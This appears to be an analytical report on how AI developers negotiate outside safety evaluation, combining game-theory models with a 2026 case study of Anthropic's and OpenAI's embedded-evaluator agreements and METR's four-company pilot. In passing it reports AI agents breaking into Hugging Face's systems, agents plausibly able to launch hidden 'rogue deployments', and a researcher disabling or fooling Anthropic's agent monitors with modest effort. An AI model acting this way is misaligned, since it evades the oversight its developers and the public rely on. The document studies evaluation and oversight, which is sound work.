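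Larger increases worked no better than small ones. All four employees reached 40 hours in 7 of 24 failing firms with a bonus of 14, against 8 of 14 firms with smaller increases, even though a bonus of 14 lowers the confidence needed in each colleague the most, to about 71% (the working paper has 76%, apparently a slip). Brandts and Cooper think the increase worked mainly as a signal to everyone to try again at the same moment.

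Many firms also kept their gains when the bonus went down again. Ten firms returned to the original bonus rate of 6 after ten rounds at 14. Eight of them had risen above zero effort by then, and four of those eight kept or regained their higher level. Brandts and Cooper make a stronger claim in the abstract of the 2006 published version, where they conclude that reducing the incentive had little effect once employees had coordinated on a higher effort.

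These employees saw everyone's effort after each round, not only the lowest. In related work, Brandts and Cooper found that groups that saw only the minimum were much less likely to recover after a bonus increase. Employees can hardly be encouraged by a willing colleague's example if they never see it. If developers behave similarly, publishing each developer's terms would do more to raise standards than publishing only the terms they have all accepted.

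### Underdal's law

In a negotiation, a reluctant party can often stop the others from acting at all, whereas nobody in these games could stop another player from choosing a high number. Klaus Naumann, a German general who chaired NATO's military committee, described the reluctant party's effect as "the slowest ship sets the pace of the entire convoy". Arild Underdal, a political scientist, proposed the "law of the least ambitious program" in *The Politics of International Fisheries Management* (1980). Where all the significant parties must agree and they consider a measure purely on its merits, Underdal wrote, "collective action will be limited to those measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party".

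In *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* (2006), Hovi and Sprinz write that the law assumes that decisions need unanimity, that states act rationally on the consequences they expect, and that states care only about their own payoffs.

The least willing member's power to decide depends mostly on the unanimity rule, since a reluctant party without a veto can only refuse to take part. Underdal later added that a party has a veto in practice only if it is "pivotal", meaning that the others cannot do without it. For example, the Kyoto Protocol on climate change came into force even though the United States rejected it.

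A formal right to outvote a reluctant member may not help much. Hovi and Sprinz cite a database of international environmental regimes in which unanimity or consensus made up 47% of the formal decision rules but 79% of the rules that governments used in practice. This suggests that negotiators often avoid outvoting one another even when the rules allow it. Members of a shared evaluation pool might do the same, even if its charter provided for majority voting.

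Unanimity can also protect ambitious measures. Underdal's law assumes that if talks fail, each party goes its own way. Suppose instead that the developers willing to accept 20, 10 and 4 days already have a common 10-day standard, which stays in force until all of them agree to change it. The third developer can't reduce it to 4 days, because the others will refuse. The economic sanctions that the United Nations Security Council imposed on Iraq after it invaded Kuwait in 1990 worked in a similar way. Any permanent member could have vetoed the sanctions at the start, but once they were in place, any permanent member could block their removal.

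This protection depends on members being unable to leave. A developer in a voluntary pool can usually escape a standard by withdrawing, and the standard then applies only to those that remain.

The order of voting matters too. Two developers might both prefer either 10 or 20 days to no agreement, with one favoring 10 and the other 20. If they vote on 20 first, the developer that favors 10 can veto it, knowing that the other will then accept 10. If they vote on 10 first, the more ambitious developer can veto it and get 20. Hovi and Sprinz use a similar example to show that unanimity can even produce the most ambitious result. This requires that each side know the other's preferences and that neither can credibly make a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

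Reluctant parties also change their minds. In the 1980s, European governments negotiated limits on pollution from large combustion plants under a unanimity rule, and Britain was the least ambitious member. Other governments compensated Britain's allies until it stood alone, and it eventually made concessions. Talks on catalytic converters for small cars had also stalled under unanimity, and an ambitious standard became possible after the European Community changed to majority voting.

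### Coalitions that members can leave

When members can leave, an agreement's terms have to be attractive enough to keep them. In *On the Stability of Collusive Price Leadership* (1983), d'Aspremont, Jacquemin, Gabszewicz and colleagues analysed this for price cartels. They called a coalition stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), Barrett examined environmental treaties, which no outside authority can enforce.

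A simplified version of these models, with five identical developers, shows the difficulty. Each unit of evaluation that any of them pays for is worth 1 to every developer, perhaps because it reduces the chance of an accident that would damage the whole industry. Providing *q* units costs a developer *q*²/2. A developer acting alone buys one unit, since a second would cost it more than 1. Each member of a coalition of *k* developers buys *k* units, because it takes account of the benefit to all the members.

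| Members | Units from each member | Total units, including outsiders' | Net benefit to each member | Net benefit to each outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 5 | – | 4.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 7 | 5 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 11 | 6.5 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 17 | 9 | 16.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 12.5 | – |

All five earn 12.5 each together, compared with 4.5 apart. But if one leaves while the other four continue, it earns 16.5. One of those four can then leave and earn 10.5 instead of 9. The departures stop at three members, where leaving brings no gain. The five then provide 11 units in total, less than half of what the full coalition would have provided.

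In this example, the largest stable coalition has three members, however many developers there are. With 20 developers, a coalition of three raises the total from 20 units to 26, compared with 400 under full cooperation. Barrett's models differ in detail but lead to the same general conclusion, that such agreements can do little when many countries share a resource.

Repeated dealings can help, because developers who expect to work together for years could threaten to stop cooperating for good as soon as one of them cheats. But the threat isn't very believable, because all of them would gain by starting again after the cheating. Barrett therefore also modelled agreements that use only punishments the other members would want to carry out. These agreements also achieve little when many countries are involved.

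Barrett's later paper, *A Theory of International Co-operation*, finds that three countries can be too many for cooperation on some problems, while 200 can be few enough on others. Cooperation among all the world's countries is sustainable only when the gains from it are small. Small groups can do better. *International environmental agreements reconsidered* gives the example of the North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty, which succeeded with only four countries. Frontier AI developers are also few, so these models do not rule out a useful agreement between them.

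An agreement can keep more members if it requires less of them. Suppose each of the five developers gives only half weight to the other members' benefits. In a coalition of five, each would then provide 3 units instead of 5 and earn 10.5. A developer that left would also earn 10.5, because the remaining four would cut back to 2.5 each. All five can therefore stay, and they provide 15 units in total, more than the 11 with the smaller but more demanding coalition.

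Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long (2021), in *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation*, study this kind of limited cooperation over time. They find that a coalition can start small and grow large, but they also find a trade-off between narrow, deep agreements and broad, shallow ones.

The five developers in this example are identical, yet free-riding alone is enough to make their agreement shallow. A shallow agreement therefore doesn't prove that one reluctant developer weakened it. The example also leaves out any rule that would cancel the agreement unless enough developers joined. Such a rule would change what a developer gains by leaving.

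### Silence as bad news

The models so far mostly explain why groups do too little. An argument about disclosure, which also applies to how open an evaluation is, suggests why they might do more. Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (both 1981), asked what a seller would reveal about a product if it could stay silent but not lie. If buyers take silence as bad news, the sellers with the best products will disclose first, which puts pressure on the rest to do the same.

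Suppose an outside evaluator gives five developers' models safety scores of 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10, and each developer may publish its score or keep it secret. If none publishes, readers will assume that each model scored the average, 50, so the developers with 90 and 70 gain by publishing. Readers then know that the unpublished scores average only 30, so the developer with 50 publishes as well. The remaining two scores average 20, so the developer with 30 also gains by publishing, and readers can work out that the last model scored 10.

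This is the reverse of the unravelling in the five-member cost example, where the members with the least to gain left first. Here the most willing member sets the pace, and the least willing member's score is exposed without its agreement.

The argument needs several assumptions. Readers must know that the scores exist and be able to trust the ones that developers publish. They must also care enough about safety for a bad impression to hurt the developer. Finally, publishing must do the developer little harm. If it does harm equivalent to losing 15 points, for example by revealing business secrets, the developer with 30 would gain only 10 points by publishing and will stay silent. A developer that has never given an evaluator access can also truthfully say that it has no score.

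Readers must also be suspicious of silence, and an experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin casts doubt on whether they are. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), one player received a secret number and could either report it truthfully or say nothing. A second player then guessed the number. The second player earned more for an accurate guess, and the first earned more for a high one. Players with high numbers usually reported them, while those with low numbers often stayed silent. The guessers were not suspicious enough of silence and tended to guess too high, so players with low numbers earned more by not reporting them.

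Guessers in the experiment needed repeated feedback to become properly sceptical. Readers of AI evaluations will rarely get such feedback, since they seldom find out what a silent developer would have scored. If they always assume a score of 50, the developers with 30 and 10 in our example have no reason to publish. The best performers would then put pressure on developers in the middle of the industry, but not on those at the bottom. Government officials and large customers may be more suspicious than the experiment's guessers, especially if an evaluator lists the developers that declined to take part.

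### Conditions for a veto

The least willing developer decides for everyone only if three conditions hold. First, the members share one result and cannot get it without that developer's consent or contribution. Second, nobody offers the developer anything, such as money or help with another problem, that would change its mind. Third, the outcome without an agreement suits the developer, as it usually does when each developer would then make its own arrangements. The arvato consent rule met most of these conditions. A joint ranking of AI models would also meet them if it had to include every developer.

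The least willing developer does not decide when the outcome depends on the total of everyone's contributions, when one developer's openness is enough for all, when a majority can impose terms that members cannot escape, or when willing developers can proceed alone and still get most of the benefit. A common standard already in force can protect willing developers from a reluctant member. Sceptical readers can too, but only where the question is what to publish.

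A low common standard can have at least three explanations: a veto, free-riding or mutual fear. One way to tell them apart is to see what happens when the most reluctant developer leaves. If that developer had been using a veto, the others should soon raise the standard to the highest level the next least willing developer will accept. In the free-riding example, when one developer leaves the full coalition, each remaining developer cuts its contribution from 5 units to 4. If each developer is holding back for fear that the others will, the departure may change very little, because each remaining developer still has to trust all the others before it does more.

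## Evaluator access negotiated one developer at a time

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to host embedded evaluators. Neither could veto the other's terms, so the less willing company could influence its rival only indirectly, if the rival saw that it could offer less without repercussions. Their agreements are a good case in which to look for this effect because the two companies made similar promises on the same day, negotiated over the same weeks, and each took on METR.

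### The September pledges

Both companies had worked with outside evaluators before, and Anthropic had already let them criticise it publicly. In March 2026, Anthropic gave METR the unredacted version of a report on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage, and METR (2026) published an assessment of the redactions. Two months later, METR (2026) reviewed part of another Anthropic risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion.

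OpenAI had given outside teams early versions of its models since GPT-4. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After this accident, OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, into its offices to examine its records of the attack. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that the researchers planned to spend two days there but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps.

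On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place evaluators inside his company. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, the evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's and could observe training, speak with staff and examine how Anthropic builds and deploys its models. Amodei also said they should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control".

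KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the same day that his company would follow Anthropic. He promised evaluators "employee-like access", and a few days later OpenAI said that they should have "editorial independence". The two companies' stated offers were nearly the same.

Altman's promise suggests that a willing developer can lead a rival to at least promise more. But OpenAI was also under heavy pressure over the Hugging Face attack and might have promised something similar without Amodei's example.

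### A minimum standard from the evaluators

Evaluators responded within a week. In the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September, more than 100 signatories called on all frontier AI companies to admit embedded evaluators on at least these terms:

- The evaluators are independent of the company, have full editorial control and do no other significant business with it.
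- Each company admits several evaluation organisations with different expertise, and lets them report disagreements.
- Evaluators can publish their methods, their findings and the terms of their access. The company may redact only within a time limit and only to protect certain critical interests, such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
- The company does not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and their funding does not depend on pleasing it.
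- Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including candid one-on-one conversations with staff.

METR published conditions of its own on 14 October. It proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and that they be open about redactions and limits on access, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. For experiments on unreleased models, METR also wanted access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have, though it described this as the ideal, not a requirement.

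A minimum standard could have given evaluators some bargaining power. If all the qualified organisations had refused to work on worse terms, a developer would have had to meet the standard or do without them. But the signatories of the September letter acted in a personal capacity, and the letter did not commit them to turn down work.

### Disputes over publication

On 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had changed, according to one of Reuters' sources.

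Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account was not accurate for all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, while new ones would have to let it comment on and approve their reports. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose that it had made major redactions.

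The two sides may have been describing the same demands. A right to remove confidential information can give a company a great deal of control if the company defines "confidential" broadly. Reuters saw a contract under which an evaluator could need the company's consent to publish such information. Information that a company considers a trade secret may also be evidence about risk. For instance, the way it rewards a model during training might be commercially valuable and also explain why the model cheats.

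The companies feared that embedded evaluators would take secrets to their rivals. One idea under discussion was to have employees watch the evaluators at work. Another was to bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The second could have let one developer's caution reduce another's access to evaluators. There are few qualified evaluators, so if Anthropic had secured all of METR's embedded staff on these terms, OpenAI would have had to wait or look elsewhere.

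METR reached agreements with both companies, so if such a ban exists, it presumably applies to individuals and not to whole organisations. METR (2026) sorts the information it receives into six levels of confidentiality, from public to internally siloed, which may make it easier for rivals to use the same evaluator. The companies had some reason to worry, though. METR disclosed in its *Updates* that attackers stole one of its access keys for public AI models in 2026 and later probed its public infrastructure. It believes they reached no sensitive information.

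Opt-in access probably influenced the report on the Hugging Face attack. METR and Redwood edited its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from OpenAI. They said they stood by their findings and, apart from the redactions, had removed nothing important to their conclusions. But they acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had affected their judgement calls. Their account suggests that the effect was small.

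### The dismissals at OpenAI

During the negotiations, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. On 1 October the company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", as Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026) reports.

The researchers gave a different account a week later. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In posts quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had told him it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR. He wrote that it gave him no details and put nothing in writing, and that "talking to METR was my job". He believed OpenAI had really fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had told him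 he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied.

OpenAI replied on 9 October that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described. In the statement, printed in full in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, OpenAI denied firing them for raising safety concerns and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. The company did not specify the breach, so outsiders cannot judge which version is right.

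The dispute matters because a right to interview employees is of little use to evaluators if the employees are afraid to talk. The three researchers warned that their dismissal was making their former colleagues afraid to do so. They also feared that OpenAI would use it as a pretext to pull back from METR, which did not happen. On 22 October, METR published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring, carried out by one METR employee and one Redwood employee, and METR was among the evaluators that OpenAI named in November.

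### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic published its terms for METR on 15 October. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The terms exclude customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture.

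Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

Only METR has these terms. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes a system of three tiers:

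- At the first tier, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is at this level and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.
- At the second, they receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public.
- At the third, they have similar publication rights to the second tier, plus access like an employee's.

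Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the current review. METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports for a year, so the tiers seem to reflect, at least partly, how long Anthropic has worked with an evaluator. According to Infobae, Anthropic lists four requirements for evaluating the most advanced models: expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish without prior restrictions. The first tier falls short of these requirements because SecureBio does not yet have that freedom to publish.

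Anthropic compares METR's role to that of bank examiners, whom regulators station inside the largest banks. But Anthropic chose METR, whereas a bank cannot refuse its examiners. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, objected to the comparison for a different reason. He said that large banks get teams of examiners with decades of established procedure behind them, and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". METR can report only on what its staff have time to read, even with no veto on publication.

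### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its agreements on 16 November. It divided the work between four organisations, each with its own subject and its own access.

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, will examine whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the four claims Apollo will test: that training did not reward subversion, that demanding tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

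METR is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions. METR can choose its own priorities within that run and sample saved versions of the model, records of the model's behaviour and OpenAI's monitoring records. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to let METR test its monitoring again.

ITPro reports that Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review the alignment tests OpenAI runs after a model's initial training and look for gaps in them. Transluce will have access only to the models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance.

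**Goodfire**, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, is to monitor training runs and help correct undesired behaviour. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and relays a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. An evaluator that mainly helps the developer may be useful, but its job differs from METR's at Anthropic.

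### The terms side by side

METR's agreement with Anthropic and Apollo's with OpenAI offer the clearest comparison, since each involves a team of six and both are fairly well documented.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Six |
| Duration | Not reported | Four months |
| Systems | Internal tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's risk teams | Selected models and training checkpoints, relevant training data, monitoring systems and computing power |
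| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons |
| Contact with employees | Staff may share information as with a colleague, outside the excluded categories | Pre-approved staff; Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with anyone else |
| Redactions | Narrow, predefined categories | Confidential information, including evidence behind conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
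| Comment on redactions | METR may say whether they were justified | Apollo may explain how they affect its conclusions |
| Publication | METR's own assessments, with no veto | Two reports, with a special rule for what employees say |
| Payment | None, under METR's general policy | Not reported |

Apollo's special rule covers anything it learns in conversation with OpenAI's employees. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo can publish this if it finds independent proof, such as a gap in the logs, or OpenAI formally confirms it. If Apollo has no such proof and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but not reveal what the engineer said.

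The agreements differ most in what evaluators can see by default. METR may see the tools that Anthropic's risk teams use unless they fall into an excluded category, while Apollo sees what OpenAI has selected for its assessment. That makes it harder for Apollo to find problems that neither side anticipated.

OpenAI's terms are stronger than Anthropic's in some respects. OpenAI has admitted four organisations, while Anthropic has only one at its top tier, so OpenAI comes closer to meeting the second condition in the evaluators' letter. OpenAI lists source code as something it may share, while Anthropic withholds model architecture. Apollo also has wider publication rights at OpenAI than SecureBio has at Anthropic. Whether OpenAI is the less willing developer therefore depends on which evaluator and which term are being considered.

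### Criticism of OpenAI's terms

Critics mostly compared the November agreements with Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, who said the assessors had "very narrow scopes" and only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None of the four could read OpenAI's internal Slack, the messaging system where staff discuss their work. Von Arx wanted evaluators to be able to interview employees because employees can point out what outsiders miss.

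Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI could dictate different terms to each assessor. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.) The article also pointed to a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements and approved of the four organisations, but he too concluded that the agreements did not meet Altman's commitment. He noted that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House Accord, the voluntary pledge that six companies had signed in late September, and did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger promise.

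OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time and share what it learns. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

OpenAI had no binding standard to follow, but it could work from the evaluators' letter, then two months old, and from METR's conditions and Anthropic's terms, both a month old. Altman had also promised employee-like access without waiting for a standard. The plan to start small and expand, as Anthropic does with SecureBio, is more persuasive for new partners than for METR, which had already investigated the Hugging Face attack and tested OpenAI's monitoring.

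The November agreements also show how little the proposed minimum standard constrained anyone. Transluce's chief executive and two of its other leaders had signed the September letter, which demanded candid one-on-one conversations and access like a senior employee's. In May, Apollo Research (2026) had warned that without deeper access, outsiders might soon struggle to verify claims about loss of control over AI. Both organisations then accepted narrower terms from OpenAI. They may well have judged that partial access was better than none, and no signatory broke a promise by accepting it.

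Accepting the terms on offer is a sensible choice for an individual evaluator. But when a developer can pick from several evaluators, one that insists on better terms may lose its place to another. The terms could then depend on the least demanding evaluator as much as on the least willing developer. There is no public evidence that OpenAI played evaluators off against each other, or that any organisation turned OpenAI down.

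### Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Other developers endorsed embedded evaluation in September without announcing terms. The evaluators' letter cites posts by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Elon Musk of xAI as calls to embed outside organisations, alongside posts by Amodei and Altman. It cites no such post from Meta.

Google, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI) also signed the White House Accord, pledging to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Microsoft is not among the signatories that NPR lists. An external auditor need not be embedded in the company, and Reuters notes that the accord did not specify how the reviews should work. Google and Meta have given deeper access before, when both shared their most capable internal models with METR for a pilot assessment in February and March 2026, but that was a joint exercise with a fixed four-week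 window rather than a standing arrangement.

News coverage of the Anthropic and OpenAI agreements mentions no embedded evaluators at any of these four companies. One of them may have a private arrangement or be negotiating one. If readers treated silence as bad news, as in the disclosure argument, a company in either position would have a reason to say so.

### Whether one company's terms moved the other's

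The strict form of the hypothesis fails here. Anthropic and OpenAI embedded evaluators even though at least one of the other four developers seems to have offered no such arrangement. If the least willing developer had set the terms for the whole industry, probably no company would have embedded them. Neither company's reported terms depend on what a competitor does.

METR's experience is more informative because it negotiated with both companies. It published its conditions on 14 October, and within five weeks it had broad access at Anthropic and a narrower assessment at OpenAI. Anthropic did not cut METR's access to OpenAI's level, and METR did not make its work with OpenAI conditional on OpenAI matching Anthropic's access. One would expect this from separate contracts, and the only harm is that METR is less able to compare the two companies.

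The weaker form, in which a developer offers less because a rival has done so, is harder to test. The main dates are these:

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 September | Amodei makes his pledge and Altman promises to follow |
| 18 September | Evaluators publish their minimum conditions |
| 5 October | Both companies are still seeking strict editorial control, according to Reuters' sources |
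| 8 October | Anthropic's talks with some evaluators have changed |
| 9 October | OpenAI says that it is finalising contracts |
| 14 October | METR publishes its own conditions |
| 15 October | Anthropic announces its terms for METR |
| 16 November | OpenAI announces its four agreements |

OpenAI announced its terms in November, a month after Anthropic, so they cannot have lowered Anthropic's. OpenAI's position in the talks might have lowered them, if Anthropic had heard of it. But Anthropic became more open in early October, while OpenAI was reportedly still seeking control, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. A simpler explanation for both companies' earlier demands is that they had trade secrets to protect. There is no report of Anthropic narrowing METR's access after OpenAI's announcement, although two weeks is hardly long enough for that to happen.

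The case for an upward effect is somewhat better. Altman named Anthropic when he promised to follow its example, and OpenAI's offer improved on its past practice. Three outside researchers spent six days on the Hugging Face investigation, or at most 18 working days between them. If Apollo's six staff work full time for four months, they will spend about 500 working days. But OpenAI was already finalising contracts before Anthropic published its terms, so those terms cannot have caused its decision to admit evaluators and could at most have affected the details. OpenAI also had the Hugging Face attack, the White House Accord and public criticism to respond to, and their effects cannot be separated from that of Anthropic's example.

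Anthropic and OpenAI made similar promises but agreed to different terms. Anthropic took 33 days after its pledge to reach an agreement that largely matches it, at least for METR. OpenAI took 65 days, and its terms fell short of what Altman had promised.

The dates cannot show what either company would have accepted if its rival had behaved differently. Anthropic might have let METR see its model architecture if OpenAI had done the same, and OpenAI might have offered even less if Anthropic had made no pledge. Drafts of the contracts or testimony from the negotiators would be better evidence.

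Renewals may also help. If Apollo's team started in mid-November, its four months will end in mid-March 2027, and OpenAI could then deepen Apollo's access, as it said it would. The hypothesis would be supported only if Anthropic cut METR's access, or refused to give new evaluators the same access, because OpenAI was still offering less.

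## Assessments that cover several developers at once

Anthropic could give METR access without OpenAI's agreement, so the less willing company had little chance to hold back the other. A joint assessment that covers several companies in one report could give a reluctant company more chance to do so. Such a company can refuse to take part, object to the common protocol, withhold what the evaluator needs for a comparison, block the disclosure of some findings, or delay publication.

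### METR's pilot with four companies

The closest thing so far to a shared evaluation pool is METR's pilot of February and March 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR studied whether AI agents working inside these companies could escape human control, and on 19 May it published the results as its first Frontier Risk Report. According to Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that helped METR structure the pilot and negotiate the agreements, METR prepared a private report on each company and a public report of more than 300 pages that summarised its findings across all four.

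According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June, METR had access to the most capable internal models at all four companies. It also received non-public information, such as how the companies themselves used and monitored these models. Some companies privately reported incidents in which their agents had misbehaved. The public report includes 44 incidents from all sources, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR also learned enough about the architecture of each company's best model to conclude that none could carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down.

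Access differed among the four companies. Anthropic also let a METR researcher work inside the company for three weeks, with access to internal systems, to test the software that monitors its AI agents for severe misbehaviour. The researcher took the place of a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR published this work separately on 26 March, almost two months before the joint report, and also used it in that report.

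METR included the Anthropic test even though the other three companies did not host one, so the least willing company did not set the depth of testing for everyone. Anthropic's openness may have made it look worse than the others, however. Readers learned that a METR researcher could fool Anthropic's monitors but learned nothing comparable about the other three companies, whose monitors may have been just as weak. A company that expects to look worse because it allowed more tests might allow fewer next time. There is no sign that Anthropic did so, and it has since given METR much broader access.

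METR's progress reports, Neal & Leroy's note and the press accounts don't say who approved the public report, whether a company could withdraw after seeing METR's findings, or what would then have happened to its data. They also don't say whether all four companies signed the same agreement. These disclosure rules would determine how much power a reluctant company had.

Under a later agreement with METR, Anthropic could veto publication of METR's review of a section of its August 2026 risk report and redact any part of the text (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic made no redactions, and METR did not change any of its conclusions. The review began before Anthropic announced better terms in October. If each of the four companies in the pilot had held a similar veto over the whole public report,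 any one of them could have stopped publication. If each veto had covered only the passages about that company, using it would have left a gap in the report, but the other companies' results would still have appeared.

| Where a company can act | What is known about the pilot | What a reluctant company might have done |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Four companies took part | Stayed out, leaving the picture of the industry incomplete |
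| Common protocol | All four supplied internal models, and METR describes an inside test only at Anthropic | Refused a test that METR wanted to run everywhere |
| Comparison | METR wrote one private report per company and one public report on all four | Withheld information that the others supplied |
| Disclosure | METR's progress reports and its lawyers' note do not set out the approval rules | Demanded redactions or, if it had the right, vetoed publication |
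| Publication date | The assessment ended in March and the report came out on 19 May | Taken longest to approve the text |

Entry is the hardest of these to judge from outside, because a company can decline an invitation without announcing it. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February did not mention the pilot, which began in February, so a company could have turned METR down in those months without leaving any public trace. Amazon, another of METR's past pilot partners, is not one of the four companies in the published report. It may have taken part in a different exercise or at a different stage, but the published accounts do not explain its absence.

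An evaluator can test a publicly available model even if its developer stays out of the evaluation. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists several evaluations that METR ran on models from two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Qwen, without the companies' involvement. But METR's pilot covered unreleased models and safeguards inside the companies, which outsiders cannot examine without an invitation.

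### Conclusions about all four companies

METR's summary of its findings describes the companies as a group. It concluded that their AI agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company.

A reassuring statement about every company is only as good as the evidence on the company that supplied least. Suppose an evaluator is 95% confident that agents at each of three companies could not hide a large rogue deployment, but only 60% confident about the fourth, because it withheld details of its monitoring. If these judgements are independent, the evaluator can be only

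0.95³ × 0.60 ≈ 0.51, or 51%,

confident that the statement holds for all four. For the first three alone, its confidence is 86%. The fourth company therefore weakens the joint conclusion a good deal, without making the evidence on the other three any worse.

The evaluator could avoid this by publishing the conclusion for three companies and naming the fourth as the exception, if the disclosure rules allow it. If the agreement forbids naming companies, the evaluator must either publish the weaker conclusion about all four or leave readers to guess which company is missing. The private reports are a partial remedy, since each company can still learn everything METR found about it.

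In the pilot, no company seems to have withheld enough to undermine the main conclusion. METR wrote that the breadth of its analysis and the depth of its access let it put limits on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed. This is METR's judgement of its own work, but it counts against the idea that every company in a shared report discloses only as much as the least informative one.

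It is less clear whether one company held up publication, which came at least seven weeks after METR's assessment ended. If all four companies had to approve the text, the slowest would have set the date for the others.

METR published its later assessment of Anthropic alone more quickly. Anthropic supplied data until late October 2026, and the report came out on 5 November, one or two weeks later. Slow joint approval could explain the difference, but so could the time needed to write a first report covering four companies in more than 300 pages. Telling these explanations apart would require the dates on which METR finished its draft and each company approved it.

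### Back to one company at a time

According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), METR meant to produce its industry-wide assessments regularly, but so far there has been only one. The only other risk assessment exercise METR lists since the pilot ran from August to October 2026 and covered only Anthropic. METR's reviews of companies' own risk reports have also each covered one company.

No source reports that any of the four refused to continue the joint exercise. The evaluator, METR, has also been short of staff. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, has complained that it cannot hire researchers fast enough, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* METR also investigated the Hugging Face attack during the same months. Eight months is also a short time for a voluntary exercise to become annual.

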